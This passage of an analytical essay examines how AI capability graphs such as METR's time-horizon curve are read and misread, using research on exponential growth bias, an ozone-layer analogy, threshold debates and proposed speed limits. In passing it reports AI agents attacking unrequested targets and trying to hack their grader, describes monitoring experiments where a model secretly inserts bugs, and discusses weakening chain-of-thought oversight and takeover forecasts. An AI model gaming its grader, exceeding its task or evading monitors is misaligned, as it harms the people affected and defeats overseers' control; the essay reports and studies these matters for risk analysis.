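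Coxon's sacrifice probably helped too. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still has a stake in OpenAI. Critics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing, but his sacrifice made that charge hard to sustain. Readers can understand giving up a fortune without the training they would need to interpret a 95% confidence interval.

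No graph seems to have played a visible part in Coxon's resignation. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces the opening post of his thread, which is a few sentences of text. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the passage of the thread that comes closest to describing a capability curve. Coxon predicts superhuman systems that can "hack anything". Without citing any measurement, he then writes that everyone has witnessed the progress and that "progress is not slowing".

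News outlets also chose images other than graphs. Axios illustrated its report from Congress with a Capitol dome made of binary code. Fortune used a portrait of Anthropic's chief executive for one article and the company's logo for another. When Lichtenberg, Lambert and Coxon tried to explain why the warning had spread, none of them mentioned a graph.

Yet the argument was about a trend. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon does not consider today's AI a threat to civilisation but worries about how fast it is improving. Hubinger likewise called the risk from current models low, and said he feared superintelligence from AI that improves itself, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team had argued the same from their curves. In September 2026 a version of that argument without the curves, from someone who had worked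 on the models, drew more than 100 million views.

The graphs may still have had an indirect influence. Coxon speaks admiringly of *AI 2027*, and on the day he resigned, Joe Rogan released a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, whose forecast had relied on METR's trend. Outsiders can't tell how much METR's graph influenced Coxon or Kokotajlo. If it did help convince them, it reached the public through people whom the public could hear and question, and most listeners would not have known that METR existed.

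## Do people read exponential graphs correctly?

Most people who look at an exponential curve greatly underestimate how much growth will follow. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes it as a tendency to see exponential growth as linear, so people expect the quantity to grow by about the same amount in each period.

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. If a series really multiplies by e^b in each period, people's answers fitted this formula:

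perceived growth factor = α × e^(βb)

Someone who judged the growth correctly would have α and β both equal to 1. α was usually 1 or a little more, but β was far too low. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar report that β was about 0.20 for most people when they saw a list of numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph, so the graph made the error worse.

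Suppose an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. It is growing about 2.7-fold each year, so after five more years it will reach 22,026. With α at 1, a person with a β of 0.20 would expect about 400, and a person with a β of 0.04 would expect about 180. Someone who extended a straight line, adding the last year's rise of 93 each year, would expect 613, which is closer than the typical reader of the graph gets.

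These exact figures may not be reliable. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the 1975 experiment as a case study in how flawed research can become self-fulfilling, and notes that scientists cited it more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. But later experiments with other methods also found that people underestimate exponential growth.

More data points don't seem to help people extrapolate exponential growth, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants also strongly overestimated the accuracy of their answers, even with money at stake.

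People extrapolate exponential series better when the numbers fall instead of rise. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. About a quarter extrapolated correctly, and the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. AI progress can be drawn this way too, for example as the falling amount of compute needed to reach a given test score. But a falling exponential flattens as it nears zero, and readers could easily think that progress has stopped.

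### Guessing the spread of a virus

The pandemic let psychologists study how people judge exponential growth in something they care about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

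In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. Half then estimated how many cases there would be after 15 days. The other half first estimated the number at three-day intervals, which made them apply the doubling one step at a time, and their final estimates were 173% higher.

### One series on two axes

Suppose the longest task an AI can complete takes a person one hour today, and this length doubles every four months. In two years it doubles six times, to 64 hours. The table shows how high each point would be on a linear axis from 0 to 64 hours and on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 64 hours.

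| Months from now | Task length | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 3% | 17% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 6% | 33% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 13% | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 25% | 67% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 50% | 83% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, very little seems to happen in the first year. A reader who stops there and extends the latest gain, four hours in four months, will expect 20 hours at the end of the second year instead of 64. A reader who sees the full two years may wrongly conclude that something dramatic happened in the last few months, even though the doubling time never changed. If the graph ran for a third year, it would end at 512 hours, the 64-hour point would be an eighth of the way up, and the apparent take-off would move to the third year.

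On the logarithmic axis, the line is straight and does not look alarming. The first step adds one hour and the last adds 32, but both steps are the same height. Someone who ignores the labels might think the point halfway up is about 32 hours, when it is eight.

The logarithmic axis is better for detecting a change of pace. Every exponential curve bends upwards on a linear axis, so a reader can't easily tell whether the doubling time has shortened. On a logarithmic axis, a shorter doubling time makes the line visibly steeper. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, starts with a linear axis to show how fast time horizons are growing, then switches to a logarithmic one to show that growth sped up in 2024.

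### Which axis do people read better?

Both versions of such a graph are accurate, unlike a launch chart with a truncated axis or misdrawn bars, but the choice of axis can change what people understand.

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. Participants said which of two six-day periods had the larger increase in deaths, answered a similar question about an invented infection, and predicted total US COVID-19 deaths a week later. A prediction counted as accurate if it fell inside the 95% range of a standard forecasting model. The percentages below are derived from the published regressions.

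| Result | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about COVID-19 deaths | 41% | 84% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 10% | 92% |
| Accurate prediction for a week later | 30% | 41% |

A score of 10% on a question with two main answers is far worse than guessing. Most people presumably chose the period when the line was steeper, which works on a linear axis but not on a logarithmic one. Romano and colleagues recommend that the media use linear axes by default.

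Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, reached the opposite conclusion. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Each volunteer saw 20 graphs, with average growth rates between 31% and 38% a day. Estimates from logarithmic axes were close to correct at 31% growth and better than those from linear axes at 34% growth. The worst underestimates came from linear axes that ran up to 10,000 cases, where early growth looked almost flat.

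The two experiments tested different skills. Romano and colleagues mostly tested whether people could tell how much a quantity had increased, which a linear axis shows directly. A logarithmic axis lets people predict exponential growth by extending a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias. Hutzler and colleagues also explained logarithmic scales to their volunteers beforehand, but people who see a chart on social media usually get no such explanation.

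A capability curve has to show both where the trend leads and how much has already changed. A logarithmic axis is probably better for the first, provided somebody explains it, and a linear axis for the second. A publisher who can print only one graph could write a few values beside the line, such as "8 hours" and "64 hours", so that readers needn't work them out from the axis.

### From understanding to worry

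Romano and colleagues also report that people who saw the linear axis were more worried about the health crisis, but this evidence is weak. In the simple comparison of the two groups, chance could plausibly explain the difference in worry (p = 0.08), and the differences in support for closing businesses, wearing masks and paying a mask tax were close to zero.

Clearer effects appear only after statistical adjustments. In the adjusted results, the odds of a more worried answer were 1.39 times as high with the linear axis. People who saw that axis wanted businesses to stay closed about 15 days longer, but they were less supportive of closing them at all. One adjustment was for how well people understood the graph, which the axis itself had changed. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create false differences, so the unadjusted comparison deserves more weight.

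Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020 for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (2020). One group saw a linear graph of cases, another saw a logarithmic one, and a third saw no graph. All three groups supported the stay-at-home order about equally and had similar expectations about when people could go back to work. More than half of respondents already gave the order the highest possible support. They may have made up their minds, or seen so many such graphs that one more made no difference.

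Lammers and colleagues did find that participants who estimated the spread step by step were more supportive of social distancing, and their higher estimates statistically accounted for the difference. In another of their studies, a three-sentence warning about exponential growth had a similar effect. Support seems to depend on whether people come to expect larger numbers, and a graph alone may not lead them to.

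### What people think METR's graph measures

People can judge the growth correctly and still misunderstand what is growing. This is a particular problem with METR's graph, because "hours" on the vertical axis sounds like the time an AI spends working.

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa lists common misinterpretations of the time horizon. The first is that it measures how long an AI can work independently. The New York Times profile of METR, as reprinted in The Star, comes close to this mistake when it says people really wanted to know how long agents "could work before getting stuck". It then correctly explains that METR timed human experts.

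An agent can run for much longer than its time horizon. For example, it could spend weeks on a thousand one-hour maths problems without having a thousand-hour horizon. METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent and many people could divide them up.

Readers can also misunderstand the 50% in the usual definition. It is the predicted chance of success, but it is easy to mistake for the share of a job that an AI can do. An agent that gets halfway through an eight-hour task fails it, and its partial work may be useless. Other readers miss the 50% altogether. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, and the profile in The Star both describe the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", although the agent is predicted to fail half the time on tasks of that length.

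METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and the most consequential misreading of the graph is that it covers all work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any office job. The graph also doesn't measure job losses or the chance that AI takes over. Yet according to The Star, technology optimists cite it as proof that general human-level AI is close, and people worried about safety cite it as proof that catastrophe is approaching.

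These examples show which mistakes writers make, but not how common those mistakes are among the public. Nobody seems to have shown METR's graph to a representative sample of people and asked them what it measures.

### How the caveats get lost

METR's full definition includes a task's length, the human expert whose time sets that length, the AI's chance of success and the kind of task. A headline has room for one or two of these. "AI can now do eight-hour tasks" reads as a complete sentence and is more exciting without the other details, so readers can't tell from the headline that part of the definition is missing.

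Even careful writers shorten the description of what the graph measures. Near the top of his explainer, Fox writes that the best models can solve tasks that take people eight hours or more. He gives the success rate several paragraphs later, and he notes in a footnote that the AI itself is usually much faster. A policymaker who reads only the opening will miss both.

A screenshot of the graph loses even more, because it shows the line, the dates and the model names but leaves out the explanation on METR's website. Corrections also arrive late. Kwa published his note nine months after the original paper. By then, time horizons had grown about sixfold and many people had already decided what the graph meant.

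### Experts who extrapolated too slowly

People who understand exponential growth can underestimate AI progress too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made a forecast that she soon found too cautious. She started from the long-run trend, in which time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the longest would grow from about five hours to somewhat under 20 by December. She raised her estimate to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

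Claude Opus 4.6 changed Cotra's mind. METR's estimate of its horizon was imprecise, but she also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March she guessed that the best horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

She avoided the classic mistake of adding instead of multiplying, but she had a problem with the growth rate. In a year, five hours grows to 20 hours if the doubling time is six months, 40 hours if it is four months and 80 hours if it is three. A few recent models can therefore matter more to a one-year forecast than six years of earlier data.

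Her revision may have gone too far. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of her January range and well below 100 hours. Newer models have come out since, so the year's final figure could be higher.

Cotra also doubts that task length will keep measuring difficulty in the same way as tasks get longer. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month-long software project is often a set of shorter jobs that several people can do in parallel. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a long project need a shared understanding that is hard to write down. But a reader who assumes that a year-long task is about 12 times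 as hard as a month-long one could be badly wrong.

Other experts have expected the curve to flatten. FAI describes a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that METR's trend only looked exponential and was really an S-curve about to level off. On the day the paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. FAI calls this kind of underestimation "exponential blindness", which is a little unfair, because real exponential growth always ends eventually and it is hard to know when. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

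### Do shorter timelines change minds?

The best recent experiment on AI forecasts and public opinion used text instead of graphs. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three groups that read about experts' predictions. The predictions were that AI would be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group.

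Forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing their jobs, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for these policies.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable. But the news story opens by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the published result.

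The survey took place in March 2024, a year before METR published its graph, when a forecast date of 2026 may have sounded absurd. People might respond differently now that they have used AI agents or seen them work. The forecasts were also about jobs, so the results may not apply to warnings about catastrophe.

Specialists don't seem much easier to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a background in machine learning rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their beliefs significantly.

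No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people a capability curve and measured whether their beliefs or policy preferences changed. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is a registered trial on how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning, with an end date of 30 September. It might include such graphs, but the registry hides the design so that participants can't find out what it tests.

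Lammers and colleagues had people estimate step by step, and their study would be easy to adapt to AI. One group would see METR's graph, a second would see it and work out the next six doublings themselves, and a third would do neither. All three would then say what the graph measures, where they expect AI to be in two years, and which policies they support.

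## Why does a rising capability curve not show harm?

Someone can correctly read from a capability curve how fast AI is improving and still see no danger. To infer harm from the curve, they have to accept five further claims.

1. The ability is real outside the tests.
2. It includes abilities that could do serious damage.
3. Someone misuses the model, or the model acts against the people it is supposed to serve.
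4. Safeguards fail to stop this.
5. Serious damage follows.

People who work on AI safety have argued about these five claims for years and may fill them in without noticing. A newspaper reader has to work them out alone, and the graph helps with only some of them.

### From ability to damage

The curve is good evidence that models are getting better at something. Agents have also improved at real work, although they do much worse at it than on tests.

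A rising capability curve is weaker evidence that the new abilities are dangerous. General and dangerous abilities tend to rise together because they draw on the same skills. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program to fix it can also find one for a thief to exploit. But a single score doesn't show which abilities a model has gained. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" as models get better at predicting text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

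The graph does not show whether a model will act against its users. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separates ability from misalignment, which is a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developers and users did not intend. In July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

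Amodei's forecast assumes that capability keeps rising along the curve while misalignment stays where it was in July. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability curve supports only the assumption about capability, while the one about misalignment is based on an incident.

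The graph doesn't show how well safeguards work either, so researchers have to test them separately. In METR's "covert capabilities" experiments, described in The Star, a model gets an ordinary task, such as writing code, and a secret instruction to insert a subtle bug, while a second AI watches for misbehavior. A model could have a long time horizon and be bad at hiding what it does, or the reverse.

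The whole argument can be written as a product:

chance of serious damage = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each *p* is the chance that one claim is true if the earlier ones are. In an invented example, they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the chance that all five claims are true is their product, 0.72%. If the curve rises steeply one year and convinces everyone that the ability is real and dangerous, the first two numbers become 1 and the product rises to 1%. If instead the safeguards become twice as likely to fail, it rises to 1.44%. Even complete certainty about the abilities would therefore matter less here than doubling the chance that the safeguards fail.

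In practice, a rise in capability probably raises the last three numbers too, because a more capable model is more useful to a criminal, better at evading a monitor and able to do more damage. But the graph's vertical axis doesn't show how much they rise.

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon alarmed some of METR's own staff in early 2026, but in May METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR didn't think Anthropic's evidence for this was good enough, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view on its evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

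### Where ozone thickness fits

Environmental agencies, including the European Environment Agency since the 1990s, sort their measurements into drivers, pressures, states, impacts and responses. Drivers are the human wants that start the process, and pressures are what people release or use up as a result. States are the condition of what is worth protecting, impacts are the injuries and losses, and responses are what people do about them.

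| Stage | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Demand for refrigerators, air conditioning and spray cans | Demand for AI, investment, competition between companies |
| Pressures | CFC emissions | Training compute, more capable models in use |
| State | Thickness of the ozone layer | How well people can monitor and control AI, how secure their computers are |
| Impacts | Skin cancer, cataracts | Deaths, financial losses, loss of control |
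| Responses | Montreal Protocol | Safety laws, capability thresholds, slower development |

In this scheme, a capability curve shows a pressure, because "state" means the condition of whatever people want to keep safe, not the condition of AI. The nearest ozone equivalent is therefore a graph of CFC emissions, which anyone who didn't know the chemistry would have taken as a sign of a successful industry.

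Ozone thickness, like a capability curve, wasn't a count of injuries. Hardly anyone lives under the Antarctic hole, and skin cancer can take decades to develop. For those cancers, the ozone record was a leading indicator, a measure that changes before harm occurs. The number of new cancer cases is a lagging indicator because it counts harm that has already occurred. Capability curves are leading indicators too, so they differ from the ozone record in some other way.

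The ozone record measured the loss of something protective, and scientists could calculate what the loss would do. With the sun at the same height, the ultraviolet light that burns skin follows a simple rule:

ultraviolet after / ultraviolet before ≈ (ozone before / ozone after)^1.2

When the ozone layer over Halley had thinned to two-thirds of its thickness in earlier decades, the ratio of ozone before to after was 1.5. The rule gives 1.5^1.2, or about 1.6, so roughly 60% more burning light reached the ground. AI has no such rule, so if the best ECI score rises by ten points next year, nobody can calculate how many more break-ins or deaths to expect.

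AI has a safeguard that resembles the thinning ozone layer. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking models to degrade further, and models to notice more often that someone is testing them. A graph of how often monitors catch a misbehaving model would show the state of this safeguard, as the ozone record did for the ozone layer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a step toward this by reporting how well people oversee the company's AI agents, alongside how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates compute.

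### The same line as good news

CFC manufacturers disputed the science, but they couldn't advertise a graph of falling ozone levels to investors, because nobody wanted a thinner ozone layer. AI companies can advertise a rising capability curve because a more capable model is a better product. It may also be better at medicine or science. Amodei's essay contains one of the year's bleakest forecasts, but it opens with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

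The curve therefore doesn't even show whether readers should want it to rise or fall. METR's own researchers also disagree about what it implies. When The New York Times visited them in April 2026, their estimates of the chance that an "intelligence explosion" would start that year ranged from under 1% to around 10%. In an intelligence explosion, AI models would build better models, which would build better ones in turn, until they far surpassed people.

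Investors may treat a warning about capability as bad news only because someone might act on it. On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed. *Who owns the AI alarm?* (Specht, 2026) reports that an index of semiconductor shares fell by more than 5% in a single session and SoftBank by more than 10%, though no model had become less capable that day. Investors may have feared a catastrophe, but worry about slower chip orders would explain the sales just as well.

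Specht also asks who gains from the alarm. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that warns about the power of its own technology is also praising it. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true. Anthropic later told prospective shareholders that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. That statement fits in both a list of risks and a sales pitch, whereas a falling ozone reading fit only in a list of risks.

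### If the damage comes all at once

The ozone comparison favours measures that lie closer to harm, but AI might not leave time to act on them. The ozone layer thinned over years, with a new reading each spring, and governments still had time to act after they had seen the damage. If a model took control of the computers that run power grids and banks, a count of AI catastrophes would stay at zero until that day, and by then people might be unable to respond. Insisting on a lagging indicator in such a case would rule out a useful warning.

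Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to 12 months and wants a pause.

The necessary lead time is easy to underestimate. If lawmakers take *R* months to respond and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, they have to begin when the horizon is at

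dangerous level × 2^(−R/d)

Suppose danger begins at a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, an arbitrary level chosen for illustration. If lawmakers take 18 months to respond and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double five times before they finish. They therefore have to start when it is a thirty-second of the dangerous level, or about 62 hours. The best AI systems' horizons are already close to that. The ozone negotiations would have been far too slow, since 13 years passed between the first warning in 1974 and the limits on CFCs.

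The warning also doesn't have to be certain. Preventing a 5% chance of $300 billion in damage is worth up to $15 billion, not counting the value of lives. A curve that supports only the first two claims may be enough to justify a warning if the stakes are high and evidence about the others would come too late.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence for this view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute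 and staffing. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic for the analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
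| AECI with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| AECI with all developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

The 1.4× figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the factors' effects on pace multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also saw no shortage of data or computing power that would stop the pace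 from rising further.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that the acceleration in AI development might apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer can grade. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

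The public also has to take much of this on trust. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep secrets that could help other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. Farman, by contrast, published his ozone readings, and other scientists could compare them with readings from their own instruments. Outsiders can compare AECI scores only for models they can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could have seen steady progress with a single jump when Mythos came out. Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to about 1.9×.

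Forecasters took the assessment very seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of this size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which some of them wrote. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. All of them now expect that milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that the assessment, a leading indicator, was a much bigger update about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack, an actual incident.

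Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks readers should separate two conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds the evidence strong that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. For that to happen, a feedback loop has to hold at three stages:

- better models have to supply much more research labour;
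- the extra labour has to speed up research even if the supply of chips doesn't grow faster;
- the extra research has to produce better models.

The assessment showed that more labour gave a large speed-up without running into a shortage of compute. This is evidence against the prediction by some economists that such a shortage would limit the speed-up immediately. It could still do so later, but even then Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks the world can't handle.

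All of this evidence concerns speed. It is a strong reason to prepare before any harm appears, because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards. It isn't evidence that a model has harmful goals or that the safeguards will fail. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low.

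### Danger lines on the curve

Companies try to show where the curve becomes dangerous by drawing a line across it. This line is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or government has said extra safeguards are required. To set one, a developer usually starts with a feared outcome, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon, and asks what a model would need to do to make it much more likely. It then chooses tests for that ability and sets the threshold low enough to leave time to put the safeguards in place.

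Scientists also set a threshold for ozone. They count a place as inside the ozone hole when its ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, the standard measure of the layer's thickness. They chose 220 because nobody had recorded lower values over Antarctica before 1979. The risk to human skin doesn't jump at that value. The threshold marks a departure from normal, and we know the departure is dangerous because less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

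Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the earlier pace, is also measured against a past baseline. Cotra points to a second condition, that automated research must plausibly be the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs. A company could double its pace by buying chips, which would be little evidence that AI had begun to improve itself.

Even when a warning threshold is exact, measurements of whether AI has crossed it can be imprecise. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators in the private version. METR thinks that the public report understated the overall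 acceleration, and that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance for safety, but it can determine whether a company has to act. This is a reason to act before reaching the threshold, particularly when reasonable estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9. It also shows a weakness in letting developers set a threshold, take the measurement and choose which parts of it to publish.

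When a journalist reports that a model has crossed a danger line, most readers will think that something terrible is now likely. METR described catastrophic risk as "low" while saying that models may have crossed a threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. A threshold helps a company decide when to prepare, but the public can't use it to judge how much danger they are in unless somebody estimates how likely the remaining steps to harm are.

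### Limiting the pace

By late 2026 several people inside the leading companies wanted to use measured capability to slow AI development. Such a policy doesn't require the curve to show harm. The Montreal Protocol limited how much CFC countries could produce and consume, and governments didn't have to wait for the ozone layer to reach a particular thickness. But the treaty weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of CFC-115 counted as only 0.6 of a tonne of CFC-11. AI capabilities have no agreed weights, and a ten-point gain in mathematics may carry a different risk from the same gain in hacking.

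Amodei's essay in September proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

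*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Outside evaluators answer part of this criticism because they can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't decide what those promises should be.

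Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree on "common limits" that no one would cross until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, the measure in OpenAI's graph, which is also called log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8, and Pachocki expects the next burst at about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5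 typically gave the right token a 37% chance, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50%. A reader couldn't tell from those two percentages that one model can break into computer networks and the other can't.

Pachocki's proposal links the pressure to a safeguard. The curve shows how close developers are to the limit, and they may pass it once monitoring has improved enough. It is unclear whether loss is the right thing to measure.

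Even comparing two companies' models takes some care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on the same page. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.71, and the second seems almost at the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting the measure wasn't hard.

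On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. He compared OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The figures here come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

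| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could worsen their loss on purpose while barely reducing the model's ability. The limit would also give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

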